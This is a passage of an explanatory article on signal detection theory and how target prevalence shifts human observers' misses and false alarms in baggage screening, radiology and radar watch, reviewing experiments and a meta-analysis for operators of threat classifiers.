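# How target frequency changes human detection and false alarms, and what this means for operators of threat classifiers

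## How misses and false alarms are measured

Target prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of cases that contain what an observer is looking for, such as a knife in a scanned bag, a tumour on an X-ray or a hostile aircraft among the tracks on a radar display. Observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect, and raise more false alarms when targets are frequent. This happens mostly because prevalence changes how much evidence people require before they say "target", and less because it changes what they can see. These effects matter to anyone who supervises a threat classifier, which is software that labels a radar contact, track or image as a threat or not and leaves a person to confirm or reject the label.

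An air-defence crew may train on simulated tracks that are mostly hostile, because a drill with nothing to find teaches little. On watch, nearly every track is friendly. The crew might keep calling tracks hostile at the rate that worked in training, or it might demand more evidence and start to miss the few tracks that really are hostile. It isn't obvious which would be the mistake. To find out, we need to measure how well the crew can tell hostile tracks from friendly ones separately from how readily it calls a track hostile.

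### Sensitivity and criterion

A yes-or-no judgement about a target can end in four ways. If the target is there, the observer scores a hit or a miss. If it isn't, the observer raises a false alarm or makes a correct rejection. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of cases that held a target, and the false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases that didn't. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither one moves merely because the mix of cases has changed. (The share of "target" calls that turn out to be right does move with the mix.)

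Neither rate means much alone, since an observer who calls every track hostile has a hit rate of 100%. Signal detection theory treats the two together. It was first used with radar in the Second World War, according to *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns), a report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. The theory represents the observer's evidence in each case as a single number, x, which varies from case to case because of noise. Targets produce a higher x on average, but the bell curves for targets and non-targets overlap, so no observer can avoid all errors. The observer picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and says "target" whenever x is above it.

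Two numbers then describe the observer. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, compute both from the observed rates:

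d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, so an observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has d' = 2 and c = 0. Observers give fewer "target" responses when c is positive (a conservative criterion) and more when it is negative (a liberal criterion).

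Scurich and colleagues collect published values of d' for a range of diagnostic tests. The value is about 0.8 for eyewitness identification of faces, 2.0 for a blood test for prostate cancer, and 1.5 to 2.7 for polygraphs. Values of 3 or more are rare. With the criterion at the midpoint, a d' of 1 means missing roughly 30% of targets and raising false alarms on roughly 30% of non-targets. Both rates fall to about 15% at a d' of 2, and getting them near 5% requires a d' above 3.

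d' and c are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Both formulas assume that the two curves have the same spread, and if they don't, a shift in the criterion alone can look like a change in sensitivity. A criterion that varies from trial to trial also lowers the measured d'. At 2% prevalence, a session of 200 cases has four targets, so the hit rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and z has no finite value at 0 or 100%. Some researchers adjust these extreme rates inwards with a standard correction, and others exclude them.

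### Where an ideal observer puts the criterion

Suppose that evidence x has come in and the observer must answer. Saying "target" pays off if the target is there, because the observer collects the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. It hurts if the target isn't there: the observer forgoes the value of a correct rejection and pays the cost of a false alarm. An observer who wants the best average result should say "target" when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, that is, when

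P(target given x) × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > P(non-target given x) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm).

Bayes's rule splits the odds of a target given x into two factors. One is the odds before looking, p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more readily a target produces evidence x than a non-target does. Rearranging, the observer should say "target" when the likelihood ratio exceeds a value that the literature calls beta:

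beta = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

One step remains, from beta to a position on the evidence axis. With two normal curves of equal spread, centred at −d'/2 and +d'/2, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x works out to d' times x. Setting that equal to ln(beta) gives the ideal criterion:

c = ln(beta)/d'

When payoffs are equal, the second bracket in beta is 1, so beta depends only on prevalence. The figures below are for an observer with d' = 2.

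| Prevalence | beta | Ideal c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 79 misses, 79 false alarms |
| 0.02 | 49 | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% | 17 misses, 2 false alarms |
| 0.98 | 1/49 | −1.95 | 99.8% | 83% | 2 misses, 17 false alarms |

In the middle row, the observer misses 17 of the 20 targets in every thousand cases. The observer's ability to tell targets from non-targets is the same in all three rows, and at 2% prevalence no other criterion produces fewer total errors. Keeping the neutral criterion would catch about 13 more targets but cause about 155 false alarms, which is a worse result if all errors count the same.

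Because the formula for the ideal criterion divides by d', the ideal observer relies more on prevalence when the evidence is weaker. At 2% prevalence and d' = 1, the ideal hit rate falls to about 0.03%, so the best policy is to almost never say "target". At d' = 3, the ideal hit rate rises to 58%. A better display or a cleaner sensor should therefore reduce misses both by moving the two curves further apart and by removing much of the reason for a conservative criterion.

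Errors in air defence or baggage screening are not all equally serious. Suppose correct answers have no value of their own and a miss counts 49 times as much as a false alarm. At p = 0.02, the first bracket in beta is 49 and the second is now 1/49, so beta returns to 1 and the ideal criterion returns to the midpoint, with 84% hits and 16% false alarms. Scurich and colleagues state the general rule that the criterion is neutral whenever the ratio of the error weights is the reciprocal of the odds. If each false alarm counts as 1, the weighted errors total about 311 per thousand cases under the neutral criterion, compared with about 813 under the criterion that was ideal for equal payoffs.

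Shifting the criterion with prevalence is not in itself irrational. An observer who demands more evidence when targets are rare is using information that it would be a mistake to ignore. The shift does harm when it leaves out the costs, as in the example just given, or follows the wrong prevalence. If a crew's criterion suited a sky that was 98% hostile, and the crew kept it under a sky that was 98% friendly, they would call about 810 of every 980 friendly tracks hostile. That figure is calculated from the model, and nobody has observed it in a crew.

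The formula has two limits as a guide to conduct. First, someone has to supply the cost ratio. Scurich and colleagues rightly describe the acceptable trade-off between the two errors as a subjective value judgement, because detection data cannot settle how many needless alerts are worth accepting to prevent one missed attack. Second, the formula assumes fixed payoffs. Biegler and Brandtzæg, in *Time-variant payoffs and signal detection theory*, point to work in which payoffs change from one trial to the next, and there the best bias can have the opposite sign from the one the standard calculation gives.

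### How far people actually shift

People move their criterion in the right direction when prevalence changes. In *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision* (Healy and Kubovy, 1977), observers saw five-digit numbers and judged whether each was the height of a man or of a woman. When one answer became more probable, they moved their criterion in the direction the theory specifies. But people usually don't move it far enough, stopping somewhere between the neutral point and the ideal one. Researchers call this "conservatism", but "insufficient shift" is clearer because a criterion that favours "no" is also called conservative.

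Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, recruited 319 people online and showed them two squares of dots for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 dots and one with 85. Participants chose the square with more dots. On some trials, a cue told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others, the sides were equally likely, but a cue told them that a correct answer earned three points on one side and one point on the other. Both cues have a beta of 3, so for a given sensitivity the ideal shift is the same. Participants received no feedback after each trial.

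When the probability cue was shown first and favoured the left, the median criterion was 0.58, against a median ideal of 0.76. With the reward cue, it was 0.19 against 0.69. Results in the other reward conditions were similar, with participants shifting their criterion roughly a quarter to two fifths as far as they should have.

The experimenters told participants that the probability cue gave odds of three to one, but it was right on only 66% of trials, which is closer to two to one. Participants shifted their criterion too little for the stated odds, where the ideal criterion is 0.76, and too much for the true odds, where it is about 0.46. Either description is defensible, and participants had little chance to discover the true odds because they got no feedback. Only the finding that they shifted too little for rewards is free of this ambiguity. The task was also a choice between left and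 right rather than a search for something that might be absent, so the results bear on how people place a criterion but provide little evidence about how long they keep looking.

One family of explanations for why people fall short is that they misjudge the inputs to their decisions. An observer may overestimate how common rare targets are, misjudge how serious each kind of error is, or think that targets and non-targets look more different than they do. Even a sensible calculation from these inputs then gives the wrong result. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a framework of this kind. How people learn the base rates seems to matter. According to *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, participants in many studies read a written summary of the base rates and then give it too little weight, whereas people who learn the base rates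 from the cases themselves are more sensitive to them.

Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, tested fairly directly whether people set suboptimal criteria because they misjudge probabilities and rewards. They first had each participant choose between lotteries to measure how that person distorted probabilities and sums of money. They then gave the same people a visual detection task with unequal probabilities and rewards, and calculated the best criterion for each person given those distortions. The participants' criteria still weren't close to it, so misjudgement can't be the whole explanation, at least for that task. The best predictor of the criterion was the slope of subjective gain at the neutral point, or how much a person stood to win by starting to move away from that point.

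This fits with how payoffs work, since they often change little when the criterion is near its ideal value. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973), a technical report, showed this for tasks in which people estimate probabilities, and a quick calculation shows the same for the dot task. At the sensitivity implied by the ideal criterion of 0.69 in the reward condition, a participant with a criterion of 0.19 would earn about 97% of the points available to the ideal observer, and one who ignored the reward cue would still earn 94%. Such small differences give participants little to learn from, even with feedback. People may also like being right. The criterion that earns the most is also the most accurate when probabilities are unequal, but when rewards are unequal, earning the most means accepting more wrong answers. That would explain why people respond less to rewards than to probabilities.

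Another explanation is matching, where observers say "target" about as often as targets occur. Matching isn't ideal. In the example with d' = 2, equal payoffs and 2% prevalence, the ideal observer says "target" on only 0.5% of cases, a quarter as often as targets appear. An observer who matched the 2% would need a criterion of about 1.25 instead of 1.95, so matching would produce the familiar insufficient shift. The evidence for matching is mixed. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* mentions a comparison of matching with two other accounts, which favored the idea that people instead set the criterion relative to the strongest and weakest evidence they expect.

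People's estimates of how often targets appear may also be biased towards 50%. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019) had observers sort tilted ellipses into two categories while the probability of each category changed without warning every 80 to 120 trials. In one of the best-fitting models, people combine a running average of recent cases with a long-term assumption that both categories are equally likely. A flexible Bayesian model in which people hold mistaken beliefs about the task fitted about as well, and Norton and colleagues prefer the running-average model mainly because it is simpler.

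Researchers have not settled on a single explanation. In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev and Denison (2018) list badly placed criteria among eight kinds of suboptimal perceptual decision, and argue that the field should stop asking whether people are optimal and build models of what they do. That seems fair advice for psychologists, but the ideal is still worth computing for a crew on watch, because responding less to costs than to probabilities could hurt their performance. Suppose an observer with d' = 2 makes three quarters of the shift that prevalence calls for but only three tenths of the shift that costs call for. These fractions are close to the dots experiment's results when the cue was shown first and shifts were measured against the stated odds. If 2% of the stream is targets and a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, the two shifts should cancel.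 Instead, the criterion ends up at about 0.88, and the observer misses 45% of targets rather than 16%. Extrapolating from a dot-counting game at three to one to a watch at 49 to one is a guess, and real operators may respond to grave costs far more than online participants respond to points.

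## Rare targets are missed more often

Unlike the participants in the dots experiment, a baggage screener or radar operator has to decide when to stop looking for something that usually isn't there. By the 1960s, vigilance researchers had found that people watching for brief signals miss a larger share of them when signals are rare. But as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a brief signal can come and go unnoticed, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. Even with unlimited time, people don't always keep looking until they are sure.

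Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Observers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs on a noisy background, and were told after each answer whether it was right. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the displays held one, about 16% when one in ten did, and about 30% when one in a hundred did. They also answered faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that a long series of correct "no target" answers lowers the quitting threshold, the point at which a searcher who has found nothing stops looking, until people stop sooner than it usually takes to find a tool.

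Distinguishing a shift in criterion from a loss of sensitivity requires the false alarm rate as well as the miss rate, so the task has to be hard enough to cause false alarms. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and four colleagues, 2007), observers searched simulated X-rays of luggage. When weapons became rare, observers missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms, while sensitivity (d') stayed roughly the same. A more conservative criterion produces this pattern, whereas a loss of sensitivity would have reduced hits without also reducing false alarms.

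The title uses the word "stubborn" because most of the remedies the team tried failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, they tried seven, including having two people search together, forcing observers to answer more slowly and mixing in other targets that appeared often. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms.

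### Did observers see the targets they missed?

Also in 2007, Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of the observers who missed a target had seen it but pressed the wrong key. Someone who has pressed the "absent" key hundreds of times may press it again out of habit and realise the mistake a moment later.

To test this, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among 3 to 18 grey, slightly blurred pictures of everyday objects. They told participants to treat the task like airport security, keeping the trials moving but letting no "dangerous" item through. Tools appeared on 50% of the trials in a block of 200, on 10% in another block of 200 and on 2% in a block of 1,000. Before each set of trials, participants read whether prevalence would be high, medium or low. They received no feedback on their answers. Half of them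 could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Misses, no correction key | False alarms, no correction key | d' | c | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 27% | 10% |

Participants with the correction key initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, a rate similar to that of the group without it, but their corrections reduced this to 10%. Over 94% of all corrections reversed a miss. People without the key must also have noticed some of their misses, because they received no feedback yet responded an average of 161 milliseconds slower just after missing a rare tool than just before it appeared.

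Fleck and Mitroff don't report d' or c, so the values in the table are calculated from their group averages with the standard formulas. By these values, sensitivity didn't change, and between 50% and 2% prevalence the criterion moved about three quarters as far as an ideal observer's would with equal payoffs. The results are this neat partly by luck, since each false alarm rate is based on only four to seven false alarms by ten people.

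The calculated values do not settle the dispute either. Researchers calculate c from key presses, so it can rise in the same way whether people have become more cautious or merely hasty. A habit of pressing "absent" adds misses and prevents stray presses of "present", and both changes raise c. Only the correction key separates the two explanations, and it does so imperfectly. Fleck and Mitroff acknowledge that someone who recognises the tool just after answering may not have known about it when they pressed the key.

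They concluded that prevalence has no influence on errors when people can correct them, but their data don't establish this. Even after corrections, participants missed 10% of the rare tools and 4% of the common ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the group had only ten members, each of whom saw only 20 targets in the 2% block, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

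Wolfe's group had tried "speeding tickets", which penalised observers for very fast answers, but misses stayed fairly high. If haste caused the misses, slowing people down should have reduced them. Fleck and Mitroff replied that observers might have waited before starting to search, that watching their own speed might have distracted them, or that the delay might have been too short to overcome their habit of answering quickly. All three explanations are possible, though none had been tested at the time.

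The dispute matters in practice because errors from hasty responses are easy to fix. A screener who notices a gun just after clearing the bag can still stop the belt. If all the extra misses were of this kind, rarity would hardly matter at an airport. Fleck and Mitroff recommended giving screeners a quick way to go back.

Wolfe's group accepted part of the objection. In one of their own easy searches, observers who pressed the same key on nearly every trial sometimes hit it when they meant to press the other one. The group tried a version with four keys, which weakened the habit by spreading the common answers over three of them. In *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009), Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe used a harder search, for weapons in realistic baggage images, and let observers correct their last answer. The observers still missed more weapons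 when weapons were rare.

In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) split each search into two parts, separated in space or time, but this didn't remove the effect either. Even observers who had to slow down and could correct their mistakes still missed rare targets more often.

Eye tracking gives another reason to doubt that hasty presses explain most misses. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which searchers looked at fewer objects per display as targets became rarer. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, many misses of rare targets occur because the observer never looks at the target before answering. Someone who hasn't looked at a weapon is unlikely to have recognised it and then pressed the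 wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff were probably right about fast and easy searches, where correction removed nearly two thirds of the misses, but the evidence is largely against their broader suggestion that rarity may not be a general cause of misses.

### Screeners and radiologists

Students searching for tools have little training and nothing at stake, so professionals might do better. Fleck and Mitroff expected radiologists to avoid the problem because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on each X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, a pace that makes pressing a key out of habit unlikely. They also cited a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease.

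Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 experiment by Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz in which newly trained airport screeners searched X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth, where the screeners found a larger share of them. The improvement carried over to the fifth set.

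Practice may have contributed to the improvement, because the target-rich set came fourth. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the screeners also received feedback only in that set. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence. Caruso and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more liberal criterion.

Targets missed in the field may be hard to see as well as rare, so a high miss rate there doesn't prove that rarity is to blame. Testing this requires showing professionals the same targets when they are rare and when they are common. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) did this with mammograms. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 cases with invented names and records, half with cancer, to the normal screening work of a hospital practice with 14 specialist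 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported spotting an inserted case, and the researchers revealed one only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours, with cancer in half of them. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the practice had missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. All six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Evans and colleagues excluded from the comparison of miss rates any laboratory reading by someone who had already seen that case in the clinic, but including these readings did not change the pattern.

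Radiologists called 20% of the healthy cases abnormal in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. A criterion shift would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Calculated from these overall rates, the criterion was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, while d' was about 1.4 and 1.8. Sensitivity may therefore have been somewhat worse in the clinic. But each case was read only once in the clinic, so the difference in d' could be due to chance, and pooling 14 radiologists with different criteria would by itself lower the measured d'.

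Prevalence wasn't the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argued that motivation should have favoured the clinic, where the radiologists believed they were reading real patients' images. The different consequences of errors are harder to dismiss as a confound. A false positive in the clinic would have sent a healthy woman for further tests, whereas one in the laboratory had no such consequence. That difference alone would make a sensible radiologist more reluctant to flag an image in the clinic, but a miss also does more harm there, which would make the radiologist more willing to flag one. The researchers couldn't have made the settings match, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would mean reading thousands of normal mammograms.

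Fleck and Mitroff relied on a 2003 result from Gur and colleagues, who found that the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve did not change with prevalence. This curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible criterion. The area under it measures sensitivity, so it should stay the same if only the criterion moves. Evans and colleagues report that Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a criterion shift. The unchanged area is therefore not evidence that radiologists miss the same share of cancers at every prevalence.

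### Targets that almost never appear

In screening, some targets may be far rarer than the already uncommon category they belong to. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs give the example of architectural distortion, one of several signs of cancer on a mammogram. Cancer is present in roughly 0.5% of mammograms, but this sign appears in fewer than 0.05%. Laboratory experiments can hardly reach such rates, since a participant would need 2,000 trials to see one target.

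Mitroff and Biggs used data from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search X-rays of bags for illegal items. The data covered more than 20 million searches (Medical Xpress, 2013). Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff, who had co-written the 2007 objection, now called the detection of such rare items "disturbingly poor".

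A general reluctance to say "target" doesn't easily explain the gap, because the same players found the common items nearly every time. Mitroff suggested that players adjusted to the frequency of each item separately and gave low priority to those that hardly ever appeared. Players also had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so some of the gap may reflect poor recognition, which would lower d' for those items. An operator might have the same difficulty with a type of hostile aircraft that has never appeared during a watch, though nobody has tested that with this game.

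### Pooling the experiments

Individual experiments on rare targets tend to be small. In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a low-prevalence condition, with targets in 1 to 30% of displays, and a condition with targets in 40 to 60%. The tasks ranged from finding a letter T among Ls to searching simulated baggage and medical images.

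They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the measurements, with a correction for small samples. For the criterion, the pooled value was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The minus sign means that observers were more conservative when targets were rare. If individual criteria follow a normal curve, a g of this size means that about 96% of observers at medium prevalence have a criterion below the low-prevalence average. The miss rate can't be calculated from g alone, because it also depends on d' and on how much people differ.

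The pooled effect on d' was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so there was no reliable change in sensitivity. Caruso and colleagues also calculated prediction intervals, the ranges in which the effect in a new study is likely to fall. The prediction interval for the criterion runs from −3.50 to −0.10, so a new study should find at least a small conservative shift, but its size could vary greatly. The prediction interval for d' runs from −0.66 to 0.92, so a new study might well find a change in sensitivity in either direction, depending on the task.

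The analysis doesn't resolve the dispute about hasty responses. Caruso and colleagues included both Fleck and Mitroff's experiment and the reply by Van Wert and colleagues, but didn't compare searches with and without a correction key. Some of the pooled shift in people's answers may come from key presses they would have taken back.

### What makes the shift larger or smaller

Caruso and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that went with larger or smaller shifts. They tested each feature separately:

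- **Feedback after each trial** went with a larger shift in the criterion than no feedback did. The coefficient was −0.97 (95% interval −1.86 to −0.08), which is more than half the size of the overall effect. The likely reason is that feedback teaches observers how rare the targets are.
- **Feedback after each block** made no detectable difference (0.14, interval −0.27 to 0.55), but all six estimates came from one publication.
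- **A larger gap in prevalence** between the two conditions went with a larger shift, by 0.054 for every percentage point. The effect of the low-prevalence level did not differ detectably between experiments with trial-level feedback and those without feedback.
- **Expertise** made no detectable difference. Radiologists and security officers shifted their criterion much as novices did.
- **The type of image and the time limit** made no detectable difference either, although the analysis of searches for simple shapes had too little data to be reliable.

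An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz (2017), with 37 effects from 13 publications, reported smaller shifts for simulated baggage and larger ones for shapes. Caruso and colleagues didn't reproduce this. They suspect that the earlier analysis treated several results from the same publication as independent, though the two samples also differed.

None of these null results proves that a feature is irrelevant. The result for expertise doesn't support the hope that training protects professionals, but it can't rule out a modest benefit. The positive results also need some caution, because Caruso and colleagues ran 24 regressions, 12 on the criterion and 12 on d', and only two were significant, with p-values of 0.034 and 0.015. At the 5% level, about one of 24 tests would be significant by chance even if no feature had an effect. However, the researchers had predicted both results, and experiments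 that vary feedback directly provide independent support for the first.

There are also signs of publication bias. Smaller studies reported larger criterion shifts, and the standard statistical test for this pattern was significant (p = 0.013). This could be because small studies with weak results stay unpublished, or because small and large studies used different tasks. Caruso and colleagues favour the second explanation and note that the prediction interval for the criterion lies entirely below zero. This offers little reassurance, because they calculated the interval from the same published results. They argue more convincingly that a moderate number of missing null results would shrink such a large effect but not remove it.

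Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the about 140 effects that met their inclusion criteria, because the original publications reported too little and the data weren't available. The missing data made every estimate less precise and reduced the chance of detecting differences between kinds of task or observer.

The range of prevalence studied may matter most to anyone concerned with very rare threats. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2 and 5%, and none was below 1%. Within that range, Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion grew roughly in a straight line with the gap in prevalence. If that line continued, going from 2% to 0.02% would add only about 0.1 to a shift of 1.8, because the gap from a 50% baseline widens by only two percentage points. But the ideal criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds, so the same step would more than double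 the ideal shift. Mitroff and Biggs also found that detection in the game followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. The straight line may therefore badly understate how conservative an operator becomes when one track in 5,000 is hostile.

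## Frequent targets raise false alarms

If people miss rare targets because they hurry to answer "absent", they should also hurry to answer "present" when targets are very common, and raise false alarms as a result.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested this prediction with a simulated baggage search, comparing 50% prevalence with 98%. At 98%, observers adopted a more liberal criterion and raised more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues add that observers missed very few targets at this prevalence. The "present" answers, now nearly all responses, came no faster, while the rare "absent" answers became much slower. Since false alarms rose without observers hurrying, haste can't be the general explanation, though it may still add to the misses when targets are rare.

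There is less evidence on very common targets than on rare ones. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues doesn't cover them, because its comparison conditions stop at 60% prevalence. Each person's false alarm rate at 98% prevalence is also imprecise, because it is calculated from the few bags without a target.

In Wolfe and Van Wert's second experiment, prevalence changed smoothly over 1,000 trials for the same observers, falling from 100% to zero in the first half and rising back in the second. The criterion and the time taken to answer "absent" followed these changes with some delay, while sensitivity (d') and the time taken to answer "present" stayed flat. The d' result is most trustworthy in the middle of the prevalence range, because the first 50 trials of such a sequence contain, on average, less than one bag without a target.

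### Two thresholds in one search

The formulas for d' and c treat each bag as a single piece of evidence that the observer accepts or rejects. Wolfe and Van Wert instead describe a search as a series of small decisions, which goes like this:

1. The searcher's attention settles on one item in the display.
2. The searcher compares the evidence for that item with a criterion. If the evidence is strong enough, the searcher says "present" and the search is over.
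3. If it isn't, the searcher rejects the item and moves on to another.
4. When the search has gone on long enough without success, it reaches the quitting threshold and the searcher says "absent".

Prevalence changes both the criterion in step 2 and the threshold in step 4. When targets are common, the searcher accepts weaker evidence for each item and so mistakes more harmless items for targets, which produces the false alarms. The searcher also searches longer before giving up, which makes "absent" answers slower. "Present" answers take about as long as before because their timing depends mainly on how soon attention reaches the target, which prevalence barely affects in this task. When targets are rare, the criterion becomes stricter and the searcher gives up sooner, and both changes add misses.

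A single overall criterion can't easily explain these response times. Suppose the searcher forms one impression of the whole bag and compares it with one cut-off, and that impressions close to the cut-off take longer to judge. A more liberal cut-off is closer to the typical bag without a target and further from the typical bag with one, so "absent" answers should slow down and "present" answers should speed up. "Absent" answers did slow down, but "present" answers didn't speed up. The single-criterion account could fit the data if the evidence needed for "absent" changed independently of the evidence needed for "present", but that would add a second threshold.

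A calculation with made-up but plausible numbers shows what each threshold contributes. The searcher inspects the 20 items in each display in random order and says "present" at the first one that passes the criterion. For a single item, d' is 3.5. The values in the last column come from applying the standard formula to the answers for whole displays, as an experimenter would.

| Setting | Distractors accepted | Targets accepted when inspected | Items inspected before quitting | Misses | False alarms | Measured d' |
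|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate criterion | 0.5% | 82% | 20 | 16% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Moderate criterion, early quitting | 0.5% | 82% | 16 | 32% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Strict criterion | 0.1% | 66% | 20 | 33% | 2% | 2.5 |
| Strict criterion, early quitting | 0.1% | 66% | 16 | 47% | 2% | 2.2 |
| Liberal criterion | 2% | 93% | 20 | 5% | 33% | 2.1 |

Early quitting alone doubles the misses, hardly changes the false alarms and lowers the measured d', although the searcher recognises each item as well as before. A stricter criterion alone raises d' slightly. When both happen, d' is almost unchanged, so a steady d' doesn't show that people search as thoroughly when targets are rare as when they are common.

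The bottom row also shows that a small change in the criterion for single items can greatly change the answer for the whole display. When the searcher accepts one distractor in 50 instead of one in 200, false alarms rise from 10% to 33%, because any of the 20 items can cause one. Quitting late raises the false alarm rate further. If the searcher checked every item a second time and judged it afresh, the rate would reach 55%.

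Researchers can change the quitting threshold without changing how often targets appear. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, a computer tracked people's eyes and added a target to the display at a chosen moment without their noticing. When targets appeared after about two seconds, people gave up on empty displays more than three seconds (25%) sooner than in a control experiment. They also inspected fewer items than people whose targets appeared after four seconds. So people seem to learn how long finding a target normally takes and use that to decide when to stop. The timing of targets also affected how long people looked at each distractor, which suggests that the two thresholds aren't completely independent.

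When targets are common, it makes sense to search for a long time before saying "absent." At 98% prevalence with equal payoffs, "absent" is the better answer only after a search that would have found about 98% of the targets present. At 2% prevalence, it is the better answer before any search.

### Saying "present" without finding anything

Someone who has found no target in a bag might still answer "present" if they know that nearly all bags contain one. The two-threshold account leaves out this possibility. In that account, a search that reaches the quitting threshold always ends in an "absent" response, so every false alarm, apart from accidental responses, must come from mistaking a distractor for a target.

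*Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (Schwark, MacDonald and colleagues, 2013) used a task that let observers reveal such guesses. Observers searched for an X among other letters, and the X was present on 96% of trials in one block and 50% in the other. They could click on the X or press a button that meant only that a target was present. Clicking on the X earned bonus points, so anyone who had found it had good reason to click. Yet observers often pressed the button, and did so more when targets were common and when the search was hard. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022) reports that the clicks were highly accurate and that most of the false alarms came from the button.

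Schwark and colleagues' later experiments make it unlikely that glimpsing the X and then losing track of it fully explains why people press the button. In a harder search, people reported a target sooner when targets were common. Their responses showed a similar pattern in an experiment where no target ever appeared, so they can't have been finding targets faster there. Wolfe and Van Wert saw no such speedup in their baggage search. Task difficulty may explain the difference, since people can only guess before finding the target if finding it takes a long time.

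An eye-tracking experiment at Michigan State University measured how guessing depends on how much of the display a person has already checked. Forty students searched 24 items for a rotated T among shapes resembling the letter L, in blocks where the T appeared on 10%, 50% or 90% of trials. The shapes didn't overlap and were easy to identify, so few false alarms should have come from mistaking another shape for a T. On a third of the trials, the students looked for as long as they liked. On the others, the display vanished after five or ten fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) and they had to answer. They learned after each answer whether it was right.

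False alarms rose with prevalence under all three viewing conditions. When students saw more of the display, they raised fewer false alarms and prevalence made less difference. Sensible guessing would produce this pattern, because each item that turns out not to be the target makes it less likely that the display contains one.

The researchers judged how sensible the guesses were by comparing them with a simple model. At 90% prevalence, each of the 24 items has a 3.75% chance of being the target before the search begins. If the searcher has cleared ten items, the model multiplies the remaining 14 by 3.75% to get 0.525. But this is the chance, before the search, that the display contains a target among those 14 items. It doesn't account for the searcher having since ruled out the other ten.

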